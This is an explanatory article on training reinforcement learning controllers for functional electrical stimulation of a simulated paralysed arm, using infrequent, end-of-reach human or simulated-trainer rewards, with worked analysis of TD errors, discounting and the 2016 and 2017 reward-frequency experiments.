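# Training reinforcement learning controllers with infrequent, delayed human rewards

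## Controllers, rewards and why a person might supply them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Usually a computer calculates the reward from measurements, many times a second and at almost no cost. When a goal is hard to measure, a person can watch the controller and supply the reward instead. People give far fewer rewards than a computer, give them later, and do not always grade the same behaviour the same way. How well the controller learns from these rewards depends on how often and how late they arrive, and perhaps also on the mix of training tasks and the length of training.

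Much of the evidence comes from a medical application, functional electrical stimulation (FES). *A Reinforcement Learning Controller for Functional Electrical Stimulation of a Human Arm* (Thomas, 2009) explains that after a spinal cord injury, people may be unable to move their limbs even though most of their nerves and muscles are intact. FES sends electrical current to those nerves so that the muscles contract. The controller decides, moment by moment, how strongly to stimulate each muscle.

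Legs are easier to control with stimulation than arms, because walking is cyclical and standing up follows much the same pattern each time, whereas a person reaches for different things in different places. Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*, give this as the reason arms need such a wide range of stimulation patterns. *Simplified control of neuromuscular stimulation systems for restoration of reach* points out that for injuries high in the neck, at the first to fourth cervical level, the system has to position the hand as well as close it, which means coordinating the shoulder and elbow.

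The arm also changes. Muscles tire within a session, strengthen over weeks of use, and sometimes spasm. A controller that plays out a precalculated pattern works only while the arm matches the model used to calculate that pattern, but one that keeps learning could, in principle, adapt to the changes.

### One reach, in 100 timesteps

Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2016) used a simulated arm in *Human-Like Rewards to Train a Reinforcement Learning Controller for Planar Arm Movement*, and the 2017 study used the same one. Its upper arm and forearm slide over a frictionless tabletop, so gravity doesn't affect its movement. The shoulder and elbow each turn between 20° and 90°. Six muscles move them: a flexor and an extensor at the shoulder, another pair at the elbow, and a third pair (the biceps and the long head of the triceps) that crosses both joints. Many combinations of the six can produce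 the same hand movement. The muscles follow a Hill model, a standard description in which force depends on a muscle's activity, length and speed of shortening. Stimulation therefore changes the force indirectly and with a lag.

The basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits this arm as follows.

- The **state** is what the controller can observe: two joint angles, two angular velocities and the two joint angles it should reach.
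- An **action** is a set of six stimulation levels, each between 0 (off) and 1 (full).
- The **policy** is the rule that turns a state into an action. "Controller" and "policy" mean the same thing in what follows.
- A **timestep** is one decision, and lasts 20 milliseconds.
- An **episode** is one complete reach: two seconds, or 100 timesteps.

One reach thus contains 600 separate stimulation levels, so a single score at the end gives little information about them.

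The state leaves out some relevant quantities, such as the lengths of the muscle fibres and tendons, which sensors could not measure in a real arm either. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. Jagodnik and colleagues made that assumption anyway, reasoning that the hidden quantities fade quickly, and accepted that mathematical guarantees of convergence would no longer apply. They also acknowledged that muscle fatigue, which the simulation lacks, could make the assumption more of a problem in a real arm.

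To give the controller something to learn, they weakened the three flexor muscles by 50%, roughly as muscle wasting does after a long paralysis. The weakness stayed fixed throughout training.

### The automated reward

At every timestep the arm model produces an automated reward, a score from a fixed formula with no person involved:

r = −0.016 × (u₁² + u₂² + … + u₆²) − d

Here u₁ to u₆ are the six stimulation levels and d is the straight-line distance from the hand to the target. The controller loses points for being away from the target and a few more for stimulating muscles hard. The highest possible reward is zero, which requires the hand to be exactly on the target with no muscle stimulated.

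The effort penalty is small. Stimulating all six muscles fully adds a penalty of 0.096, the same as being 0.096 distance units from the target, and stimulating them at half strength adds 0.024. For comparison, the target zone in the 2017 study has a radius of 0.075 units. Distance therefore dominates the penalty for most of a reach, and effort starts to matter once the hand is close. Because the distance penalty applies at every timestep, slow reaches also accumulate a larger penalty than quick ones.

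The formula has no term for whether the path is straight, whether the hand swings past the target and comes back (beyond the distance this adds), or whether the movement looks human, so two reaches with the same total can look quite different. Some of these omissions are easy to repair. The simulated trainer in both arm studies, a program that issues rewards in place of a person, grades overshoot with a few lines of code. Naturalness is harder to add. Jagodnik and colleagues describe natural, effortless-looking movement as the ultimate goal of their work, and they expect that programming this directly would be extremely challenging, while a person can judge it at a glance. That is plausible, but neither study measured it.

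### Actor and critic

The controller in both studies is an actor-critic, a design with two parts. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state if the actor carries on as it is. Each part is a small neural network with six inputs and ten hidden units; the actor has six outputs and the critic one. Every 20 milliseconds the program goes through the same cycle:

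1. The actor computes six stimulation levels from the current state.
2. The program adds some random variation, the exploration noise, and stimulates the simulated muscles with the result.
3. The arm moves, and the program reads off the new state and the reward.
4. The critic compares what happened with what it had predicted. The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error, positive when things went better than predicted.
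5. Both networks adjust. The critic corrects its prediction, and the actor shifts towards the noise if the TD error was positive and away from it if negative.

Formally, the action is u = S(A(s) + σn), where A(s) is the actor's output in state s, n is the noise, σ sets its size, and S is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each of the actor's weights w then changes in proportion to

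δ × n × ∂A/∂w

where δ is the TD error and the last factor measures how strongly that weight affects the output.

Suppose the weakened elbow flexor leaves the hand short of the target. If the noise adds a little stimulation to that muscle and the hand gets closer than the critic predicted, δ and n are both positive and the actor learns to stimulate the muscle more. If the noise reduces stimulation and the result is worse than predicted, both are negative, so their product is still positive and the actor again learns to stimulate the muscle more. Without noise, n is zero and the actor does not change, so the controller cannot improve without sometimes trying actions other than the one it currently rates best. The noise here drifts smoothly from one timestep to the next, so a small change in stimulation lasts long enough to affect the movement.

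All this depends on the critic's predictions being roughly right. If they are poor, the TD error can reinforce a bad push and discourage a good one. Thomas, whose thesis developed the controller used in the later studies, knew of no proof that this continuous form of actor-critic converges to a good policy, and relied on the intuition above and on experiments.

### Starting from a conventional controller

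In preliminary experiments the actor-critic did not learn the arm task well from scratch, so Jagodnik and colleagues started it as a copy of a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, one of the simplest kinds of feedback control. A PD controller takes each joint's current speed and its distance from the target angle, multiplies them by fixed numbers called gains, and adds the results to get the stimulation for each muscle. Two joints give four quantities, and each of the six muscles has a gain for each quantity, so there are 24 gains.

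With the gains that Thomas tabulates, for example, the controller stimulates the main shoulder flexor at about 0.51 when the shoulder is half a radian (about 29°) short of its target and the elbow is on target and still. Once the shoulder is turning towards the target at one radian per second, the speed gain reduces this to about 0.35, so the muscle eases off before the arm arrives.

In earlier human trials that Thomas recounts, this PD controller brought the hand smoothly to the goal, where the hand oscillated and usually settled within a second. But the gains often needed retuning from one day to the next, and even within a session, and spasticity made the subject's biceps contract unpredictably. Thomas simulated the spasm by adding a constant 20% to the biceps stimulation. Even a controller with an extra term that accumulates past error, its gains still tuned for the arm without the spasm,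 then overshot the target by about 23 cm (assuming arm segments 30 cm long) before it eventually settled.

The actor first learned to reproduce the PD controller's outputs from examples, by supervised learning. The critic then trained while the actor stayed frozen, so that the critic's predictions matched the copied policy before any real learning began. There is also a practical reason to start from a copied policy. An earlier simulated arm controller by Izawa and colleagues needed between 2,500 and 8,000 trials to learn, and Jagodnik and colleagues consider that many trials unacceptable for a person wearing the system.

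The controllers in the arm studies began with a reasonable policy for a healthy arm and then had to adapt it to a weak one. This choice limits what the studies can establish, because sparse rewards that are sufficient for adapting a policy might still be too infrequent to teach reaching from scratch.

### What a person adds, and at what cost

A human trainer does not have to know which muscles to stimulate or be able to describe a good movement. The trainer only has to watch and give a score, which can be as crude as plus or minus one. A person may notice qualities that sensors do not measure, and may consider where a movement is heading as well as where the hand is now. One user may want speed and another a slow, steady hand near a cup of coffee, and an engineer designing the controller cannot know this in advance. These preferences may also change over the years, and occasional scores would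 let the controller adapt to them.

In the arm studies, the program usually multiplies the score by a fixed weight and adds it to the automated reward that the formula gives at that timestep. The formula provides a baseline that the person or simulated trainer builds on. The 2016 study also trained some controllers without the formula, using only the simulated trainer's single score at the end of each reach.

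Reaction time is the most obvious drawback of human rewards. People take 0.3 to 0.8 seconds or more to press a button after seeing something, which on this arm is 15 to 40 timesteps. A reward given during a reach would arrive long after the stimulation that earned it, and the controller would have to determine which earlier actions it applied to. The 2017 study avoided the need for fast reactions by asking for a single rating, from −2 to +2, after each reach had ended, and allowing four seconds to give it. The controller therefore received only one human reward per 100 timesteps.

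Human attention is also limited. Rating 500 reaches took about an hour, and each of the ten volunteers in the 2017 study did it five times. No one would keep that up in daily life with a prosthesis, and developing a controller takes many thousands of episodes before anyone wears it. Jagodnik and colleagues therefore began with simulated trainers. For the same reason, they suggest letting a program handle the early training and any quality that a formula can capture, and leaving the subtler, more personal judgements to the user.

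People also score inconsistently. Some are more generous than others, and the same person may score the same movement differently on another day. A simulated trainer always gives the same movement the same score, which is one reason to be careful about using it in place of a person.

The argument from personal preference remains mostly untested. The ten volunteers were neurologically intact and rated an animation that showed the hand as a dot. They could judge how a reach looked, but not how it would feel in their own arm or whether it would get a fork to their mouth.

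### Stimulated limbs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to control real paralysed legs. *Neuromechanics-based Deep Reinforcement Learning of Neurostimulation Control in FES cycling* (Wannawas, Subramanian and Faisal, 2021) describes a cycling controller trained on a personalised model of the rider's muscles that accounts for fatigue. Part of the system helped a paraplegic cyclist win silver among nine teams at Cybathlon 2020, a competition for people who use assistive technology.

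In *A Novel Functional Electrical Stimulation-Induced Cycling Controller Using Reinforcement Learning*, Coelho-Magalhães, Azevedo Coste and Resende-Martins (2022) let the algorithm learn during the ride. The participant, a 40-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury, pedalled a tricycle for more than 3.5 km. A conventional controller held his cadence near 35 revolutions per minute while the learning algorithm tried nine combinations of raising, lowering or keeping the strength and width of the electrical pulses. A formula calculated the reward from cadence error and electrical charge, without using the participant's judgement.

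Research on arms is further behind. *Towards AI-controlled FES-restoration of arm movements* (Wannawas and Faisal, 2023) extended reinforcement learning to three-dimensional reaching in computer models. Arm research in optimal control, which calculates stimulation from an explicit model of the limb, seems to be at a similar stage. The arm studies listed in a 2025 scoping review, *Optimal control driven functional electrical stimulation*, include a simulated reaching controller and trials with five and nine able-bodied volunteers.

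The more striking recent results with paralysed people come from brain interfaces. FES Center (2025) describes an ongoing trial in which electrodes in the motor cortex detect a person's intention to move and implanted FES electrodes carry it out in the paralysed arm. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that researchers at the Feinstein Institutes had restored hand movement and touch to a man with complete tetraplegia, using a brain-computer interface, AI, and stimulation of the spinal cord and brain. Such an interface can carry a command to move, but training a controller by reward also requires a judgement of how well the arm performed the movement.

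*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) is an older but closer precedent. It showed that sparse rewards from a person could train a simulated prosthetic arm that takes its input from muscle signals. Jagodnik and colleagues left trials of stimulated arms with tetraplegic users to future work. Nobody appears to have since published such a trial using the paralysed user's own ratings as the reward, although a small clinical study would be easy to miss.

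## Sparse, infrequent and delayed rewards, and how credit reaches earlier actions

Researchers use "sparse" and "delayed" for several different problems, and a controller that copes with one may fail on another. A hypothetical reach by the simulated arm helps to distinguish them. As the arm extends towards a target, its weakened flexor muscles should begin to brake it around timestep 30, but the controller stimulates them too little. The hand enters the target zone at timestep 40, slides out of the far side at 45, comes back at 70 and rests there until the reach ends at 100. To improve, the controller has to learn to stimulate the flexors more from about timestep 30.

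### Five kinds of scarce or late reward

A trainer may reward only a few timesteps. Suppose a program checks the hand at every 25th timestep and gives a reward if the hand is in the target zone. On this reach, it gives nothing at timesteps 25 and 50, then rewards at 75 and 100. Each reward is prompt and correctly reflects the hand's position at that moment. But the hand first passes through the target between two checks, so the program doesn't reward that pass.

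In Thomas's "Delayed Reward Test", the program added up the automated rewards and delivered the sum once every 0.4 seconds, or 20 timesteps. Thomas expected this to slow learning, because the controller makes a twentieth as many updates, and it did. Raising the actor's learning rate partly compensated, but in a typical run at 20 times the original rate, the average penalty per reach rose to about double its starting level after 80 reaches.

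Judgements can also go missing at random, because an observer who means to comment continuously will sometimes look away or hesitate. The observer might comment on the overshoot in one reach and only on the start in the next, so over many reaches every phase gets some feedback. The effect of a missing judgement depends on how the program records it. The rating scale in the 2017 arm study ran from −2 ("very poor") through 0 ("OK") to +2 ("very good"). A program that recorded a missed rating as 0 would give a terrible reach the same reward as an acceptable one.

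An end-of-episode score sums up the whole attempt in one number. A trainer who disliked the overshoot might give +1 at timestep 100 instead of +2. The score doesn't show that the overshoot lost the point, and it arrives 70 timesteps after the braking error.

Because observers take time to react, their rewards get attached to the wrong moment. Jagodnik and colleagues put the lag for a button press at 15 to 40 timesteps or more, based on a 1989 study of video-game play. If an observer sees the hand leave the target at timestep 45 and presses a button for "bad", the press registers somewhere between timesteps 60 and 85. At timestep 60 the hand is on its way back, and at 85 it is resting on the target. A controller that applies the press to its current action therefore learns to avoid the right behaviour. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) point out in *DQN-TAMER* that the lag also varies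 with the observer's concentration and the complexity of the situation, so the program cannot simply subtract a constant.

Finally, a person may judge only some of the reaches, perhaps one in ten, or stop after the first hour. Each score would be as informative as before, but the controller would have fewer scores to learn from.

Arakawa and colleagues used simulated observers to study some of these problems separately. A learner navigated an 8-by-8 maze, and the observer gave +1 for each step that brought it closer to the goal and −1 for any other. When feedback was less frequent, every method that used it learned more slowly and reached lower rewards. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, a method that learned only from the observer stagnated, while one that also learned from the maze's own rewards kept improving.

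Adding the observer's feedback to the maze's reward helped a standard learner when the feedback was immediate, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers made 60% of the feedback one step late and 10% two steps late. In a maze, consecutive steps can go in opposite directions, so praise that arrives one step late may reinforce a mistake. Very short delays matter less for the arm, because its stimulation at timestep 31 is much like that at timestep 30. However, a lag of 15 to 40 timesteps is long enough for the reach to enter a different phase.

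The arm studies focused on end-of-episode scores, and the 2016 study also varied the spacing of rewards within a reach. When Jagodnik and colleagues describe their rewards as sparse and delayed, the delay is mostly the wait from an early stimulation to the end of the movement. Neither study tested reaction-time lag, because even the people Jagodnik and colleagues recruited scored each reach only after it ended. The studies also did not test the effect of leaving some reaches unscored, since the simulated trainer scored every reach and the participants were told to do the same.

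### The TD error in continuous time

How much a final score can teach depends on how far its influence travels back through the reach. Both arm studies use a form of actor-critic that Doya (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*, derived for systems that move smoothly, such as a swinging pendulum. It starts from the value V, the quantity that the critic tries to predict:

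V(t) = ∫ e^(−(s − t)/τ) × r(s) ds, over all times s from t onwards

Value is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly a reward's weight falls with delay. A reward τ seconds away counts for about 37% of its full amount, and one 2τ seconds away for about 14%.

If the critic's predictions are right, they must change in a particular way as time passes:

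dV/dt = V/τ − r

Value rises as an expected reward gets closer, which is the V/τ term, and falls as the reward is paid out, which is the −r term. The TD error measures any departure from this rule:

δ = r − V/τ + dV/dt

The TD error is positive when the reward is larger than predicted, or when the arm moves into a state whose predicted value is higher than expected. An action can therefore produce a positive TD error at a timestep with no reward, which lets a late reward influence earlier behaviour.

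A toy problem in Thomas's thesis shows the effect. An agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and receives a reward of 1 only for reaching one corner. Each additional move from the goal multiplies a cell's value by 0.9. After learning, the predicted value is almost 1 in the cells beside the goal and 0.14 in the opposite corner, 18 moves away. From any cell, a move towards the goal now leads to a higher value, so the agent gets useful guidance even in cells where it has never received a reward.

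The arm's controller works in timesteps of length Δt, so the program replaces the rate of change with the difference between two successive predictions:

δ(t) = r(t) + (1/Δt) × [(1 − Δt/τ) × V(t) − V(t − Δt)]

The factor 1 − Δt/τ is the discount, the fraction of its value that a future reward keeps for each timestep of waiting. Jagodnik and colleagues give τ as 0.1 without a unit. Thomas's thesis, their source for the number, uses it in an equation with a timestep of 0.02 seconds, so τ must be 0.1 seconds. The discount is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.8, and value shrinks by a fifth for every timestep between a state and the reward that follows it.

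### Eligibility traces, and the actor's lack of one

In the simplest version of this method, a TD error corrects only the prediction for the state that the arm has just left. A surprising score at timestep 100 would change the prediction for timestep 99 on the first reach, timestep 98 on the next similar reach, and so on. The critic would need dozens of repetitions before the score affected its predictions for the middle of the movement.

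Eligibility traces speed this up. Each weight w in the critic's network has a trace e, which grows when the weight affects the current prediction and fades afterwards:

κ × de/dt = −e + ∂V/∂w

dw/dt = η × δ × e

Here κ is the trace's time constant and η is the critic's learning rate. When a TD error occurs, the program adjusts every weight in proportion to its trace, so predictions for states from several timesteps ago change immediately.

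Doya derives the trace's exponential fading from the definition of value. If an unexpected reward arrives, the prediction for a state t seconds earlier should rise by the reward times e^(−t/τ), and predictions for later times should not change. A trace with κ equal to τ makes this correction. A shorter trace passes back less of the correction directly, so the rest must be learned through repetition. Doya's method does not allow κ to exceed τ. Thomas set both to 0.1 seconds, the longest trace permitted for that discount. In Doya's simulations, traces made learning more efficient and more stable than the one-step method. Traces carry information back sooner, but they don't change how heavily distant rewards are discounted.

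The published algorithm keeps traces only for the critic, so the actor's update uses only values from the current timestep. When a score arrives at timestep 100, the actor adjusts the stimulation it would give in the arm's final state, according to the noise at that moment. No stored record links the score to the flexor stimulation at timestep 30. Earlier actions can get credit only through the critic. The score first changes the critic's predictions, which then produce different TD errors at earlier timesteps on later reaches.

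The slow drift of the exploration noise reduces this handicap a little. In Thomas's settings, the noise's time constant is far longer than a reach, so when an earlier push causes a TD error, the noise usually still has the same direction. This helps because muscles respond late. The muscle settings in the thesis include time constants of 40 and 60 milliseconds, or two to three timesteps, and the arm then needs more time to accelerate. Thomas also made the noise large enough for human trainers to see its effect but small enough not to hide the underlying movement.

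Better reaching does not by itself prove that credit reached earlier actions in this way. In the settings that Thomas found to learn fastest, the critic's learning rate was zero, so its traces had no effect, but the controller still adapted to a simulated biceps spasm. It even improved, though less reliably, when Thomas replaced the TD error with random negative numbers, a result Thomas could not explain. The critic's learning rate was above zero in the 2016 study, but these results are still a reason to be cautious about inferring the mechanism from a rising success rate.

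### How much of a reach a final score can teach

The discount determines how much a reward counts at each earlier timestep. The weights below are calculated from the formula 1 − Δt/τ; Jagodnik and colleagues do not report them. The last column uses a time constant of one second for comparison.

| Timesteps before the reward | Time before the reward | Weight when τ = 0.1 s | Weight when τ = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
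| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.1 s | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.3 s | 0.035 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.5 s | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 1 s | 0.00001 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 2 s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

With the constant that the arm studies used, a final score loses half its weight about three timesteps back and 95% about 14 back. On the invented reach, the hand has been resting in the target since timestep 70, so the controller can learn directly from the score to keep the hand still during roughly the last quarter of a second. The score has almost no direct effect on what the controller learns about earlier actions.

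The braking error occurs at timestep 30, 70 timesteps before the score, so the score's weight there is about 0.0000002. The automated reward measures distance in lengths of an arm segment, which Thomas takes to be 30 cm. A final score of +2 therefore counts for about as much at timestep 30 as moving the hand a ten-thousandth of a millimetre closer to the target for one timestep.

The point lost for overshooting is also assigned to the wrong behavior. It slightly lowers the predicted value of resting in the target, which the controller did correctly. The state doesn't record the path, so the critic can't distinguish a hand that arrived cleanly from one that overshot and came back.

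Yet Jagodnik and colleagues report that end-of-episode scores from the simulated trainer, which marks down large overshoots, generally produced straighter reaches with less overshoot than the automated reward alone. The equations suggest two indirect ways these scores could reach earlier actions. First, the state doesn't include the time, so the critic makes the same prediction for resting in the target at timestep 70 as at timestep 100. That prediction settles near the average of the discounted final score over the whole rest. For 30 timesteps of rest, the average is about a sixth of the final score, whereas a critic that was given the time would predict only 0.1% of it at timestep 70. Arriving at the target then produces a positive TD error, which rewards the last few stimulations before arrival.

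The other route is the neural network itself. Thomas classes these networks as global approximators, meaning that a change made for one state alters the output for every other state. What the actor learns while holding the hand still may therefore improve or worsen its braking. Neither arm study measured how much each route contributed.

Earlier in the reach, the direct learning signal comes mostly from the automated reward. This reward arrives at every timestep, so the controller is penalized for moving the hand away from the target without having to wait until the end. If the flexors brake too weakly at timestep 38, the penalty for the growing distance begins soon after timestep 45, when about a fifth of its weight still reaches the stimulation at timestep 38. The short horizon still limits what the controller can learn from this reward. Braking at timestep 30 immediately slows the approach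 and prolongs the distance penalty, while its main benefit comes 15 or more timesteps later and has a weight of 0.035 or less. The automated reward should therefore be better for learning late, hard braking than early, gentle braking.

The controller can also rely on the policy it copied from the PD controller for the start of the movement, where controllers trained on the final score alone have little else to rely on.

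Suppose a person pressed buttons during the reach, and the same weights applied. Even after the fastest reaction, 15 timesteps, only 3.5% of the reward's weight would reach the action the person meant, and after 40 timesteps only about 0.01% would. Most of the credit would go to whatever the arm was doing just before the press, unless the program first matched the press to an earlier action.

### The cost of a longer horizon

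Raising τ to one second increases the discount to 0.98 per timestep, so about a quarter of the final score's weight reaches the braking error at timestep 30. But it also makes the effect of one good push harder to detect. The controller varies six stimulation levels at every timestep, and each variation affects the rewards that follow. The value of a state depends mainly on the next five or so timesteps with a discount of 0.8, but on about 50 with 0.98, so the effect of the push is mixed with the effects of many more variations.

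If the reward at each timestep varied independently with the same variance, the variance of the discounted total would be that variance divided by 1 − γ², where γ (gamma) is the discount. This multiplies the variance by about 2.8 for a discount of 0.8 and about 25 for 0.98. The total would therefore be about three times as noisy at 0.98, measured by its standard deviation, and averaging away the extra noise would take about nine times as many reaches. Rewards on the arm are not independent from one timestep to the next, so the real ratio will differ. A good critic can also reduce the noise by replacing much of the actual future reward with a prediction, although it has to predict further ahead when the discount is higher.

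A longer horizon can work, at least when rewards are frequent. Thomas's controller adapted well to the biceps spasm under two early settings that used a time constant of one second, with an automated reward at every timestep. Other parameters also differed, so this is not a clean comparison with 0.1 seconds. Thomas adopted the shorter constant and a matching trace to satisfy Doya's condition that a trace must not outlast the discount, not to suit end-of-episode scores. Jagodnik and colleagues then used 0.1 seconds in all the learning experiments of the 2016 study, so it remains open whether their controller would have learned more from a final score with a longer time constant.

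## How reward frequency affected the simulated arm

Jagodnik and colleagues tested reward frequency in two of the four experiments in their 2016 study. Experiment 1 compared four reward schemes, and Experiment 2 took one scheme and gave its rewards less and less often. In both, the most successful controllers received a reward at every timestep that the hand spent in the target zone. But these controllers also received more reward in total and were rewarded for almost exactly what the study counted as success, so it is hard to say how much of their advantage came from frequency.

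### Scoring a reach from −2 to +2

The simulated trainer scores each reach once, at timestep 100, based on whether the hand is in the target zone, whether it has stayed there for at least 100 milliseconds, and how far it overshot. Overshoot, as Jagodnik and colleagues defined it in 2017, is the hand's greatest distance from the target, in any direction, after it first enters the zone. With arm segments of 30 cm, the zone extends 2.25 cm from the target, and the two overshoot limits used in scoring are 3 cm and 6 cm.

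The program goes through these conditions in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. The hand is in the zone, has been there for at least 100 ms, and overshot by less than 3 cm: **+2**.
2. The hand is in the zone and has been there for at least 100 ms, whatever the overshoot: **+1**.
3. The hand entered the zone but is now outside it, and overshot by less than 6 cm: **−1**.
4. The hand overshot by more than 6 cm: **−2**.
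5. None of these applies: **0**.

Here is how the rule scores some invented reaches.

| What the hand does | Overshoot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the zone halfway through and stays | 2 cm | +2 |
| Swings past, comes back and rests for the last 30 timesteps | 5 cm | +1 |
| Does the same after a much wilder swing | 15 cm | +1 |
| Enters the zone, then drifts out and stops nearby | 4 cm | −1 |
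| Passes through the zone and stops well beyond it | 12 cm | −2 |
| Swings past and gets back for only the last 3 timesteps | 8 cm | −2 |
| First enters the zone 3 timesteps before the end | 2 cm | 0 |
| Stops 4 cm short of the target | None | 0 |
| Never moves | None | 0 |

The zeros are odd because a hand that never reaches the target can score higher than one that does. A hand that stops 4 cm short of the target gets 0, while one that reaches it and then drifts 4 cm away gets −1. The program records an overshoot only after the hand has entered the target zone, so it never marks down a hand that stays outside, even if the hand doesn't move.

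With no other reward, this could encourage a controller to hold back. If every attempt either succeeds and earns +1 or goes well past the target and earns −2, attempting the reach beats staying still only when more than two thirds of attempts succeed. With +2 for success and −1 for failure, the threshold is one third. Adding the automated reward, with its constant distance penalty, removes most of this incentive. Controllers trained on the final score alone don't seem to have learned to hold back, since they succeeded more often than the PD controller they started from.

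The choice of five levels came from earlier tests on the same arm, in which Thomas replaced the continuous automated reward with three, five or seven fixed values. The controller learned about as well with five as with seven, but noticeably worse with three. Jagodnik and colleagues then designed the scoring rule so that the five scores would be reasonably balanced over a preliminary set of 500 reaches, because a rule that nearly always gave 0 would have given the controller very little information.

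### Experiment 1: four reward schemes

For Experiment 1, Jagodnik and colleagues randomly generated ten movements, with an average distance of 31 cm from start to target. Each training run lasted 500 reaches and mixed the ten movements, so the controller practised each one 50 times. The researchers made ten runs with each of these schemes:

- the automated reward alone;
- the final score alone, once per reach;
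- the final score and the automated reward together;
- a reward of 0.1 at every timestep that the hand was in the target zone.

Jagodnik and colleagues call the last of these "cumulative" rewards. "Zone reward" is a clearer name, because the program doesn't save anything up.

All four groups of controllers succeeded more often than the PD controller. With the automated reward alone, the success rate didn't improve over the 500 reaches. The success rate was higher with the final score alone, and slightly higher still with the final score and automated reward together. Controllers trained on the zone reward improved substantially.

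To test these differences, the researchers compared the last 100 reaches of each run using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all 40 runs and checks whether the four schemes' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They did for both dwell success and settling time, which is how long the hand took to complete 100 ms in the zone (p < 0.001 for each). The results for each pair of schemes are below.

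| Comparison | Dwell success | Settling time |
|---|---|---|
| Zone reward against automated reward | Higher (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Zone reward against final score alone | Higher (p = 0.0017) | Shorter (p = 0.0022) |
| Zone reward against final score plus automated reward | No significant difference | Shorter (p = 0.0077) |
| Final score plus automated reward against automated reward | Higher (p = 0.0417) | No significant difference |
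| Final score alone against automated reward | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Final score alone against final score plus automated reward | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The zone reward was also the only scheme that produced a shorter settling time than the PD controller. But settling time excludes failed reaches, so a controller that succeeded only on easy movements could appear fast.

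When the controller received only the final score, the results did not differ significantly from those with the automated reward, though ten runs per scheme could easily miss a moderate difference. Experiment 1 therefore provides evidence only for adding the score to the automated reward, and the p-value for that comparison, 0.0417, is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Experiment 4 gives much stronger evidence for the combination (see "Stability over long training").

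All ten runs of each scheme used the same ten movements. The p-values therefore reflect how much results varied between runs on those movements, and provide little evidence about how the schemes would compare on other movements.

The study also doesn't make clear whether the controllers with the zone reward received the automated reward too. They probably did, because the study's formula for total reward adds the two, and the study describes only the final score as a reward "used alone". If so, the cleanest comparison is with the controllers that received the final score plus the automated reward, because the two groups differ only in the reward added to the automated one. In that comparison, the zone reward had no significant advantage in success. Its significant advantage over the final score alone could come partly from the automated reward.

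Frequency by itself doesn't explain the ranking either. The automated reward arrives at all 100 timesteps, more often than any other reward in the experiment, while the zone reward doesn't arrive until the hand reaches the target. Yet the controllers with only the automated reward had the lowest success, and controllers given a single score per reach did at least as well as they did.

### Experiment 2: the same reward, less often

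Experiment 2 compares frequencies more directly. Jagodnik and colleagues kept the zone reward at 0.1 and varied the spacing, the number of timesteps from one possible reward to the next. They tested every spacing from 1 to 10, then 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50, 75 and 100. With a spacing of 100, the controller could earn only one reward per reach, at the end.

The researchers describe this as a test of delay, but no reward arrived late. The controller simply received fewer of them.

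Each run repeated a single movement 500 times. The movement was large, at 79 cm, and relied heavily on the weakened flexor muscles. It was nearly the longest possible, since the joint limits allow only about 81 cm with 30 cm arm segments. A reward spacing that worked badly here might have been good enough for a shorter reach.

The researchers made several runs at spacings of 1 and 2 but only one at each of the other 16 spacings. The error figures they report for their fitted curves imply a total of 34 runs, which would put 18 at the two shortest spacings.

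They fitted one curve to dwell success over all 500 reaches and another to net learning, which is the success rate in the last 100 reaches minus the rate in the first 100. With x as the spacing, the curves are:

success (%) = 21.34 × x^(−1.618) + 39.53

net learning (percentage points) = 30.42 × x^(−0.9315) + 11.12

The first curve accounts for 88% of the variation in success and the second for 78% of the variation in net learning. They give these values:

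| Spacing | Possible rewards per reach | Success | Net learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 61% | 42 points |
| 2 | 50 | 46% | 27 points |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 15 points |
| 100 | 1 | 40% | 12 points |

Both measures fell by about 14 percentage points when rewards came at every other timestep instead of every timestep. This was two thirds of the total drop in success between spacings of 1 and 100, and slightly under half of the total drop in net learning.

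The data are much less informative about longer spacings. Between spacings of 3 and 100, the success curve falls by only 3.6 points, the same as the typical distance between a run and the curve. With one run per spacing, a slow decline would be hard to distinguish from no decline. The evidence that net learning keeps falling is stronger but still limited. Its curve drops by about 10.5 points over the same range, with a typical error of 6.9 points.

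### Is success proportional to frequency?

Success was 61% at a reward spacing of 1, and the fitted values are 46% at a spacing of 2 and 40% at both 10 and 100. In their results, Jagodnik and colleagues describe success as relatively flat at all spacings above 1. This is much closer to the data than the statement in the 2016 study's abstract that reward frequency is "proportional to learning success". Strict proportionality would put success at about 30% at a spacing of 2, 6% at 10 and less than 1% at 100.

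The claim describes net learning better, but only for the part above a floor. As the spacing grows, the net learning curve levels off at about 11 points. Each time the reward frequency halves, the part above that floor shrinks to 52% of its previous size, close to the 50% that proportionality would give. The success curve levels off at about 40%, and the part above that floor shrinks to 33% of its previous size with each halving, so it falls more steeply than frequency does. More than half of the runs were at spacings of 1 and 2, so the exact shape of either curve at wider spacings is uncertain.

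The floors are hard to interpret because Experiment 2 had no runs without the zone reward. If the automated reward was present throughout, the controller might have gained those 11 or 12 points from that reward alone. The improvement at a spacing of 100 therefore doesn't show that the controller learned anything from one zone reward per reach.

### Frequent reward also meant more reward

Each zone reward was worth 0.1 at every spacing, so a controller that received fewer of them also received less in total. If the hand enters the zone halfway through a reach and stays for the last 50 timesteps, the controller receives 5.0 at a spacing of 1, 2.5 at 2, 0.5 at 10 and 0.1 at 100. The total falls almost in proportion to the frequency, so the fitted curves could equally well describe the effect of the size of the total reward.

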